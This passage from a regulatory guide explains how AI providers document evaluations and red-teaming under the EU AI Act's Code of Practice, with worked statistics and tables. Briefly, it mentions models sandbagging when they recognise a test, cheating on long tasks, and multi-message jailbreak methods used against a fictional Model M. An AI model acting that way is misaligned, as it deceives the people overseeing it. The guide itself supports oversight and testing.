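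- the signatory knows of no other difference, and has no other reason, that would suggest a material increase in the risk.

The margin of error can determine whether a new model passes the comparison. Suppose two models are equally capable and the signatory compares them on ten benchmarks with independent random errors. The new model has roughly a one-in-two chance of scoring higher on each benchmark, so without a margin, the chance that it scores no higher on any of the ten is only about one in a thousand. Some margin is necessary, but a signatory that chooses it after seeing the scores can make almost any small increase look negligible. The signatory should set the margin beforehand and record the date.

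A model that qualifies still needs a Model Report explaining how it meets the criteria. The signatory does not have to obtain an independent external evaluation for the risk on which the model qualifies, give outside researchers free access after release, or publish a summary. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates. These exemptions suit a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but are of little use for a new flagship that outscores its predecessor.

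The choice of reference model is the weakest part of the route. A model can serve as a reference if it has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model already on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 can serve without meeting either condition. The signatory must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but the model doesn't have to have been tested to the Code's standard. If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or to complete all the steps it skipped.

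### The public summary

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The signatory is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. It could argue that the public needs no summary because the AI Office already has the full report. The opposing argument is that publication nearly always helps to assess the risk, because outside researchers find flaws that both the company and the regulator miss.

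CSET criticises the measure for significantly reducing public scrutiny. The Code already lets companies remove sensitive commercial information and details that would help attackers, such as a precise account of how a filter fails, so their legitimate need for secrecy is a better argument for a redacted summary than for no summary. A signatory that publishes no summary hasn't necessarily broken the Code, and a published summary may omit details that readers need to judge the tests.

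### What the annex alone would leave out

If a provider that hasn't signed the Code prepares only the entries in Section 2 of Annex XI, the AI Office receives much less information than it would from a signatory.

| Information | Section 2 of the annex alone | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Only on request | By release, or within 15 business days with an interim report |
| Why the provider accepts the risk, and when its reasons would fail | Not required | Required |
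| Scores across versions and test settings | Only on a wide reading | Required |
| Comparison with human performance | Not mentioned | Required where applicable |
| Raw inputs and outputs | Not required | Five random samples per relevant evaluation, more on request |
| Testers' access and resources | At most on a wide reading | Required |
| Security mitigations | Not mentioned | Required |
| Plans for the next six months | Not required | High-level description |

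The AI Office can ask for most of the missing items, but it has to know what to ask for, and the model may have been in use for months by the time it asks. It cannot obtain transcripts that the provider has deleted.

The European Commission tries to narrow this gap in its FAQ on the Code. It expects non-signatories to report their measures and explain how these ensure compliance, for example by comparing them with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models. Drafting something close to a Model Report before release would therefore save a non-signatory work. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has released into the public domain an example framework based on the Code, which includes a part on the contents and updates of Model Reports.

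### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and separately listed xAI for the safety chapter only. The Commission's April list had 28 names besides xAI. By September, eight mostly little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The Commission gives no reasons, though signatories may withdraw at any time. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) still named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories in October.

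The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many Model Reports the AI Office receives. Many of the companies listed have probably never trained a systemic-risk model, and for them the safety chapter is optional. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Signing also shows only that a company intends to follow the Code. OpenAI has gone further by publicly describing how its safety work matches the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, but this is the company's own description and does not replace a Model Report.

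Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the September list. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*, 2025). On 30 November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its Muse agent (Κωστάκη, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, Cyprus News Agency, 2026). If the agent runs on a systemic-risk model, Meta must hold the Section 2 documentation for that model, but it has made no commitment under the Code to deliver a Model Report.

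## How to write up evaluation strategies and results

A signatory can reuse text between its Section 2 documentation and its Model Report, so it needs only one entry for each evaluation. Any provider should draft most of that entry before the test begins, because it ought to decide which risk to assess, which test to use and what the pass mark is before it has a score. An account written afterwards tends to make those decisions look tidier than they were.

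### The Code's standard of rigour

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour". Samwald and colleagues define this rigour as a combination of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A result has *internal validity* if it is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test and free of methodological flaws that could undermine it, such as counting tool crashes as model failures. A signatory can show this with large samples, measures of statistical significance, steps to keep test questions out of the training data, or repeated runs under different conditions.

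*External validity* means that the result is a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A signatory might show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and where it differs from real conditions. For example, a written quiz on laboratory methods can have no errors and still be a poor guide to whether a novice could do the lab work with the model's help.

*Reproducibility* means that other people obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A signatory can show this with a successful repeat of the test by an independent party, or by sending the AI Office enough data and code to repeat it. Reproducibility doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a test with errors in its answer key will produce the same wrong score every time.

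The glossary offers these kinds of evidence as examples, so a signatory may use others, but its evaluations must have all three qualities. Quick automated checks during development are exempt from Appendix 3, and the signatory should label them in an entry so that nobody mistakes them for full evaluations. The Code also defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a provider that has fully followed a published best-practice guide could still fail to meet that standard.

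### State the risk and the question

Readers cannot judge whether a test was suitable from an entry headed only "biological risk". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) offers a more useful approach in its proposed reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under its first criterion, a report names the type of actor, the route to harm and the model capability that would enable the actor to cause it. In the paper's example, the actor is a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. A model that gave them PhD-level laboratory advice in an accessible form would be worrying.

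The provider should ask only questions it can answer with its test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines "material uplift" as the increase in an adversary's capability over what other public tools, such as internet search, already allow. Measuring that increase requires comparing a group of people who have the model with a group who don't. Putting a set of questions to the model alone can show whether it answers as well as a specialist, but can't measure the increase.

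Even in a study with two groups, calling the effect "uplift" can prejudge the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A safer question for the documentation is "Does access to the model change how many participants complete the protocol?"

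### Choose a test and justify the choice

The best-known public benchmarks are the easiest to cite and often the least relevant. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how far common benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) that the Code names as sources of systemic risk. They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies used. They then analysed six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total:

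- MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects;
- BBQ, which tests for social bias;
- CommonsenseQA;
- Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks;
- TruthfulQA, which tries to draw out common falsehoods;
- Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions that the companies' reports did not mention.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then assigned each question to one or more of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. Human experts had labelled a sample of 597 questions as a check. Cohen's kappa between the model and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

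| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
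| Automating AI research | 0 |

The six benchmarks also had no questions about two propensities, collusion and conflict with other AI systems. On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions were about hallucination and 31.2% were about unreliability.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the results under the Code's four specified risks. Coverage was 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The 88.2% figure is misleading because it includes every question on hallucination and bias as evidence about manipulation. Many of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

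The analysis leaves out tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although the survey of company documents lists them among those that OpenAI and Anthropic used. The zeros therefore show that six general benchmarks miss the most dangerous capabilities, but not that every public test does. This is still enough to rule out a Section 2 entry based on MMLU and similar benchmarks.

A provider that borrows the study's categories should add two from the final Code, which lists 14 capabilities and ten propensities. The study omits the capacity to cause serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights, and it combines misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values, which the Code lists separately.

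By September 2026, public tests were available for all four risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models. They altered each item in four ways meant to preserve the harm, such as new wording or a new framing, and also placed it in a simulated workplace scenario. They left the original wording out of the final scores because models may have memorised it. Scoring each item by its worst altered version instead of the average lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

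Part of that fall is arithmetic. If a model responds safely 95% of the time under each of five conditions, independently, its average is 95%, but it responds safely under all five only 0.95^5, or about 77%, of the time. That is 18 points lower, even though the model does equally well under every condition. In addition, a human checker judged that only 83% of a sample of the altered items still tested the original harm.

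The index is a useful list of candidate tests, but its scores mainly measure how safely a model responds. A model that refuses every dangerous request could score well even if it were capable of answering them. A provider that needs to know what the model could do without its safeguards also has to run a capability test.

The justification in the file can be brief, but it should state which capability the test covers, whether the answers are public, and whether the best models already score near the maximum. If the provider changed a public protocol, the justification should describe the change and its likely effect. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored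 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran its harder version, in which the model must find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had therefore missed a real improvement, although OpenAI had not ignored SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only after OpenAI's report.

In-house tests need fuller explanation because the reader can't look them up. Providers should state who wrote the questions, who checked the answers and why no public test would do, and include a sample question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions on biological weapons but no sample question, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or planning. Providers starting from nothing can use the four-stage method for building customised assessments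 drafted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

A signatory's evaluation strategy can't consist only of scores, because Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody anticipated when writing the test questions.

### Fix the criteria and metrics before the run

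STREAM requires a report to explain which scores would indicate that the model has a dangerous capability, which would indicate that it doesn't, and whether the developer chose these ranges before running the evaluation. Some scores may fall in neither range. For example, a model that fails an easy test of laboratory knowledge almost certainly can't give expert help, but passing the test is only weak evidence that it can. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% is strong evidence against the capability, while a score of 60% or more means only that further testing is needed.

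The provider also has to decide how to treat a score close to the limit. It could raise the alarm only when the score itself exceeds the limit, or whenever the margin of error includes the limit. The second rule is more cautious and will cause more false alarms. Either can be reasonable, but the provider has to choose before it has the scores, as with the margin for comparing a new model with a reference model.

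The plan should also state the number of runs. Suppose a model's true success rate on a type of question is 65%. It has about a 20% chance of scoring 62% or less on a random set of 200 such questions. If the provider tries four fresh sets and reports only the lowest score, the chance of reporting 62% or less rises to about 60%.

Scoring rules for unusual runs can matter even more. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

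No single rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats suits every purpose. A cheating run is a failure if the evaluation tests whether the model can be trusted to do a long task properly. If it tests whether the model has the skill to do the task honestly, a cheating run leaves this unclear, and excluding such runs may be fairer. But excluding them makes the model look better than it is if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't otherwise do. The entry should define cheating, give the number of cheating runs and report the score under each plausible rule. The cheating also belongs in the entry on loss of control, because it is evidence about that risk.

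A dated plan, filed with an outside body or in a system that records every change, would let an official check that the criteria were set before the results were known. Companies have been weak at setting criteria in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* criticises earlier OpenAI and Anthropic assessments for relying on experts' qualitative judgments, without control groups or statistical thresholds fixed beforehand.

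### Record the set-up

The entry should name the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active. If the provider tested only an earlier version than the one it released, STREAM calls for an estimate of the difference in capability between the two. Testing versions with and without safeguards is worthwhile. STREAM points to cases where the version without safeguards unexpectedly scored lower on dangerous tasks, possibly because the training that removed refusals also damaged the model's skills.

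Appendix 3.2 sets the standard for elicitation. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise two risks: that testers draw out too little of the model's ability, and that the model deceives them, for instance by underperforming on purpose when it recognises a test. The techniques include better prompts, fine-tuning, tools and more computation per answer. At a minimum, signatories must match:

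- the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario;
- the conditions in which they expect the model to work, including planned products and known uses of similar models that they can't exclude for their own.

A provider that plans to sell its model with a code-running tool therefore can't rely on a test without one. The harness can change a score greatly, so its settings belong in the entry too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives an example from cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran on two open-source models. The baseline settings were a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the model's choices are), ten samples per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), and access to Python and a command line. A provider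 can report these settings in one sentence, and the AI Office's staff will probably know to look for them because the office took part in the tests.

Appendix 3.4 covers the testers. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code lists three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and peer-reviewed, or widely used;
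- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

The team also needs adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The team needs enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. This includes designing or adapting the test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. A provider that allowed only five days should explain why that was enough. Twenty days can also be too few. Under the Code, security measures must withstand outside attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That standard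 concerns model theft, but if a misuse scenario involves a similar group, four testers with 20 days will need better access or more computing power to match it.

### Report the score with its uncertainty and a baseline

In a hypothetical example, a provider asks Model M 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions, once each, and it answers 124 (62%) correctly. The provider had set an alarm level of 65%. Model M's score is below that level, but this does not establish that its ability is also below it.

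The standard error measures how far the score would typically vary between random sets of 200 similar questions. For a success rate p on n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 62% on 200 questions gives √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 3.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 55% to 69%, and the alarm level is well inside that range.

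If the score stayed at 62%, the provider would need about 1,000 questions for the whole interval to fall below 65%. With 200 questions, the interval would have been below 65% only if Model M had answered 116 or fewer correctly. The provider could have calculated beforehand that 200 questions were too few to distinguish a score in the low sixties from the alarm level.

The calculation assumes the questions are independent. Suppose instead that they came in 40 groups of five, with each group about one experiment and a correlation of 0.2 between answers in the same group. The variance would then be 1.8 times as large (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2), and the interval would widen to about 53% to 71%.

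Running the same questions again reduces the standard error less than adding new ones. With five runs of each question, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points if all the questions were equally hard for the model, but would stay at 3.4 points if the model always gave the same answer to a given question. Real tests fall between these two cases. NIST AI 800-3 proposes generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) for such data and illustrates them with 22 language models on three benchmarks. Whatever method a provider uses, it should report the number of questions and the number of runs separately, because "1,000 answers" could describe very different amounts of evidence.

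The simple formula is unreliable for small samples. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 3 completed attacks in 10 attempts. The formula would give an interval of about 2% to 58%, while the exact method gives about 7% to 65%. The exact method includes every true success rate that would produce 3 or more successes at least 2.5% of the time and 3 or fewer at least 2.5% of the time. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the exact interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%.

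Whether ten attempts are enough depends on whether the evaluation is meant to show that the model can carry out an attack or to estimate how often it would succeed. One completed attack is enough to show that the model can do it under the test's conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of the success rate. An attacker would need about 15 attempts on average at a rate of 7%, and fewer than two at 65%. An entry that reports "30%" should therefore state whether the figure is meant to show that the attack is possible or how often it would succeed. Runs with no successes need a different kind of bound, which matters most in red teaming.

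Providers should also report a human baseline with the score where possible. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores by human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of theirs on three more. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test. The provider should therefore state who the participants were, how it recruited them, which version of the test they took and what help they had.

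### State the limitations and how the provider looked for them

Item 1 requires a method for identifying limitations. The entry should describe a search that could have found some, such as reading a random sample of failed runs or asking a second team to repeat part of the test. A statement like "The test may not reflect real-world use" applies to almost every test and suggests that nobody searched carefully. Providers can also search the training data for the test's canary string, a unique piece of text that authors put in test files so that developers can detect them.

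Suppose the provider of the invented Model M spends perhaps a day reading all 76 wrong answers and finds that six were refusals, even though it tested a version with reduced refusal training. If Model M could have answered all six correctly, it would have scored 130 out of 200, or 65%, which is the alarm level. Refusals alone could therefore explain why the score fell below that level.

Graders need the same scrutiny. If people marked the answers, the entry should report how often they agreed with each other. If another AI model marked them, the provider should compare a sample of its marks with experts' marks, because automated graders have favoured answers from their own family of models.

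### A bare entry and a full one

Both entries in the table describe the same test of Model M, and every detail is invented. The bare entry has something under most of the headings in item 1 and might pass on a narrow reading.

| Part of the entry | Bare entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and question | Biological weapons | Novices with modest funds might obtain expert laboratory advice. Does Model M troubleshoot laboratory work as well as a specialist? |
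| Test | Internal biology benchmark | 200 short-answer questions, each on a different procedure. Two microbiologists wrote them and two others checked the answers. Public tests had answers online. One redacted question attached |
| Criteria | Alarm level of 65% | 65%, five points below the specialists' average. The provider treats the level as reached unless the whole 95% interval is below it. Plan dated 2 February 2026 |
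| Metric | Accuracy | Share of questions correct, one attempt each; refusals count as wrong |
| Model version | Model M | M-14, with reduced refusal training. The released version, M-16, scored two points higher on a general science test |
| Elicitation and harness | Not stated | Web search, temperature 0.7, limit of 50,000 tokens per question. The team chose the best of six prompts on 40 separate questions. Without search, M-14 scored 51% |
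| Team and time | Not stated | Four people, two with PhDs in microbiology; 23 business days |
| Result | 62% | 124 of 200, or 62%; standard error 3.4 points; 95% interval 55% to 69%. No other full runs |
| Grading | Not stated | Two graders, unaware of whether a person or a model wrote each answer, agreed on 91% of answers (kappa 0.81) |
| Baseline | Not stated | 12 microbiologists with PhDs and web access averaged 70% |
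| Limitations | The test may not reflect real-world use | The team read all 76 wrong answers and found six refusals, which could raise the score to 65%. The questions do not test practical skill at the bench |
| Conclusion | Below the alarm level | Not established as below the alarm level. The provider treats the level as reached |

The full entry would take about a page, and it leads to the opposite conclusion from the same 124 correct answers. It also reveals weaknesses that a critic could use, such as the small number of specialists behind the baseline. A provider may prefer the bare entry for that reason, although Measure 7.3 requires signatories to supply much of the same information.

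### STREAM and what has followed it

STREAM is the closest thing to a checklist for such an entry. It has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baselines, and interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller standard, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, designed STREAM for published reports, but nearly all of it suits a confidential file.

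| Subject | Code of Practice | STREAM version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All systemic risks and all kinds of evaluation | Benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities |
| Quality of the test | Requires rigour, qualified testers and adequate time | Covers only the reporting |
| Pass marks | Risk tiers in the company's Framework | Score ranges for each test, and whether the developer set them beforehand |
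| Examples | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs | At least one question and answer, and how typical they are |
| Graders | Agreement between graders is one possible sign of internal validity | Separate criteria for the graders, the process and the level of agreement |
| Human baseline | Comparison where applicable | Details of participants, results and conditions, or reasons for having no baseline |
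| Disagreement over the results | No specific entry | Any notable disagreement |
| Sensitive details | Confidential treatment by the AI Office | The developer may omit them if an independent body confirms that it has seen them |

A provider can score full marks on STREAM with a badly designed test if it describes the test fully. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The standard is useful to an official because full reporting makes it possible to recognise a bad test.

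Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. No report met the other seven, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what would prove the conclusions wrong. Entries for individual tests met fewer criteria. The best entry in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. All three reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly for their detail, so the results indicate the better practice of early 2025, not what companies do now.

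McCaslin and colleagues called their standard version 1 and expected to revise it. Later guidance has mostly dealt with other parts of the problem. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to running automated benchmarks, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, followed in July. It does not cover red teaming, interpreting results, building new tests or agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools and works through long tasks. For agentic evaluations, it refers readers to NIST's draft and a METR protocol.

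STREAM excludes red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, although McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to apply to both. A few of its criteria mention agentic tasks, for which a report should give the number of subtasks and define success. A provider writing up a cyber evaluation can start from these criteria and add the harness settings, the limits on time and tokens, and its rule for handling runs in which the model cheats.

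## How to record adversarial testing and model adaptations

Red-teaming may find no problems because the safeguards are strong or because the attack was weak, so the provider has to describe the attack as carefully as the result. Reporting only the number of testers and how long they worked might satisfy the narrowest reading of item 2, but it would not show how hard they tried.

The provider should open the record before testing starts and add to it every day. Red teams change their methods as they learn, and people who write from memory tend to remember the attacks that worked and forget the ones that failed, which are the evidence that a safeguard held.

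### The testers and the attacker they stand for

The record should state how many people took part in the adversarial testing, what they know about the risk, who employs them and, for an internal team, whether they report to the people who want to release the model. Samwald and colleagues list red teaming as a method of model evaluation, so in a full risk assessment a signatory's red team needs the same qualifications, elicitation effort and time as its other evaluation teams.

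Signatories' testers have to match the elicitation skills of likely attackers, so the plan should describe the attacker's skill, money, time, access and knowledge of the safeguards. Someone with an ordinary account can change only what they type. A customer who can fine-tune the model through the provider's service can try to train the refusals away, and anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without filters. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to withstand such attacks, taking into account how the company releases the model. If a company publishes its weights, red-teaming only through a chat window misses the attacks that access to the weights makes possible.

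The record should also list the safeguards that were active during each test. If a filter blocked 460 of 500 requests, the model answered only 40, and the test is weak evidence of what the model would do for someone who got past the filter. Appendix 3.3 ties the depth of this testing to how heavily the signatory relies on a safeguard. A company that justifies a release mainly by its filters should expect to show more attacks on those filters than on anything else.

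### Attempts, success and the decision to stop

An attempt could be one message, one conversation or a day's work towards one goal. The provider should choose the definition beforehand, since a 40-message conversation could count as one attempt or 40. It should also record the hours worked, because a specialist may spend a week preparing a single serious attempt.

The definition of success changes the result even more. Suppose the model refuses 470 of 500 requests. Of its 30 answers, six contain accurate technical information, and one goes beyond what the tester could have found with a search engine. The provider could truthfully report a success rate of 6%, 1.2% or 0.2%. The strictest definition is probably closest to the harm, but the six accurate answers still belong in the record, because a more skilled attacker might have built on them.

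Readers also need to know why the team stopped testing. A team that completed a planned 500 attempts has given better evidence than one that stopped because the launch date had arrived. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that nobody compels providers to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. This is slightly too strong for signatories, since Measure 10.1 obliges them to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, though they have to produce these records only on request.

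### Linking findings to versions and fixes

The annex puts adversarial testing and model adaptations in one item. Documenting them together is practical because fine-tuning and alignment training change the model's weights, which can change how the model responds to an attack. Providers often use these methods to repair a failure that a red team has found. Training for an unrelated purpose, such as better accounting, also changes the weights and may weaken the model's refusals. A red-team result therefore applies to the version tested, and the provider has to show that it still holds for the next version.

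Under the Code's glossary, a signatory also cannot test only the version that behaves best. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

A version log records the tests and the model changes together. The example below is for a fictional Model M, whose red team tried to obtain dangerous laboratory advice.

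| Version | Adaptation and reason | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| M-14 | Reduced refusal training, for capability tests | None, because it has few safeguards to attack |
| M-15 | Full refusal training, to prepare for release | 150 attempts with one method, which spreads a request over several messages; 9 succeeded (finding A-3) |
| M-16, released | Fine-tuning on examples of such requests, to fix A-3 | 500 new attempts with 20 methods, 25 attempts for each method, including the A-3 method; none succeeded |
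| M-17, planned update | Fine-tuning on accounting tasks, for customers | 200 attempts; none succeeded |

A reader can trace A-3 from discovery to fix and see that the retest was weak. The method succeeded 6% of the time on M-15. Even if the fine-tuning had no effect, there was about a 21% chance (0.94^25) that 25 independent attempts would all fail. The provider would have needed at least 49 attempts with this method to bring that chance below 5%.

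The retest also needs newly worded prompts. If the provider trains the model on the nine successful conversations and then repeats them, a pass shows only that the model has learned those nine. Under the Code, signatories should report related limitations, for example that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify.

Providers often fix a failure outside the model, for instance by tightening a filter. The weights then stay the same, so the filter needs its own version number. If a provider decides not to fix a failure, it should record who accepted the risk and why.

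Findings continue to arrive after release. Outside evaluators who have free access under Measure 3.5 may publish theirs. The signatory's disclosure procedure must state that the signatory can't delay publication beyond 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The log should therefore include the date the signatory learned of each finding, which shows how long it has to fix the weakness before it becomes public.

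### What 500 failed attempts show

M-16 withstood all 500 attempts, but its true failure rate may still be above zero. If each attempt independently has the same probability p of succeeding, all 500 fail with probability (1 − p)^500. This equals 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%. Any higher p would make this result less than 5% likely, so 0.6% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The provider should state that the bound is one-sided, because the exact two-sided method used for ordinary scores would give about 0.7%.

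An attacker who can try many times is likely to succeed even if each attempt has only a 0.6% chance. At that rate, 500 independent attempts against M-16 would have a 5% chance of all failing, and 1,000 would have a 0.25% chance (0.05²), so an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The test doesn't rule out a rate this high, though the true rate may be lower. To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, the provider would need about 58,000 attempts with no successes.

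These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true in real testing. The red team used 20 methods with 25 wordings each. If all the wordings of a method succeed or fail together, the team has run 20 independent trials, not 500. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, for the share of similar methods that would work. The provider should report the number of distinct methods beside the number of attempts and give both bounds.

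Real attackers also break the assumption. They learn from refusals, combine methods and tell each other what works, so one success can lead to thousands. They also try methods the testers never thought of, which no calculation from the test can cover. Dependence between attempts sometimes works against the attacker, since someone who repeats one bad trick 1,000 times may never succeed. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated suspicious requests could also object that few people will get 1,000 attempts. The objection is fair if the provider has tested its suspension system, including against people who open new accounts.

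The 0.6% bound also applies only to M-16. The 200 clean attempts on M-17 give a bound of about 1.5% for that version. Combining the two tests would lower the bound to about 0.4%, but the provider can combine them only if it has evidence that the accounting training left the refusals unchanged.

### When the Code requires outside testers

Annex XI lets providers choose between internal and external testers. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, however, signatories must also have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for the systemic risk in question, in addition to doing their own evaluations, unless one of two exemptions applies. Providers that haven't signed the Code are not bound by this requirement.

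One exemption covers any risk on which the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The other covers a signatory that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator even though it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. That signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

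A signatory could abuse the search exemption by offering a fee so low, or access so limited, that no good evaluator would accept. It could also start the search too late. If the call and the evaluation each take 20 business days, together they take eight weeks, not counting time for contracts. The record should therefore include the date of the call, the terms offered, the number of applicants and the reason for each rejection. It should also show how the signatory changed its safety margin, since otherwise it is hard to see how the signatory accounted for the uncertainty.

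To qualify, an external evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in model evaluation, and appropriate information security. It must also agree to protect commercially confidential information if it needs access to any. The Code's definition of independence excludes anyone who depends on the signatory financially, but it doesn't specify how much paid work creates dependence. Recording the share of the evaluator's income that comes from the signatory would let the AI Office judge the evaluator's independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about these questions.

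Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to include any available reports by external evaluators in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, and to explain its choice of evaluator based on the qualification criteria. If no external evaluator took part, the signatory has to justify using one of the exemptions. It must respect existing confidentiality obligations and let the evaluators control the publication of their findings. Including a report doesn't imply that the signatory agrees with it.

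Because only "available" reports must be included, an evaluator who gives only an oral briefing leaves nothing to include. A signatory can prevent this by requiring a written report in the contract. Readers should also check what the external evaluators did, since Appendix 3.5 requires external model evaluations but doesn't specify red teaming. A firm that ran only a knowledge benchmark may satisfy it without having attacked any safeguards.

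The Code complicates the version log because signatories must not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This rule helps keep test prompts out of later training data, but a provider can hardly fix a failure that it isn't allowed to examine. The contract should therefore let the evaluator release the transcripts of successful attacks and withhold the rest. Both sides should also use the same version and finding numbers.

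Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office's first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, covered independent external evaluations, among other topics.

### Recording the access that testers had

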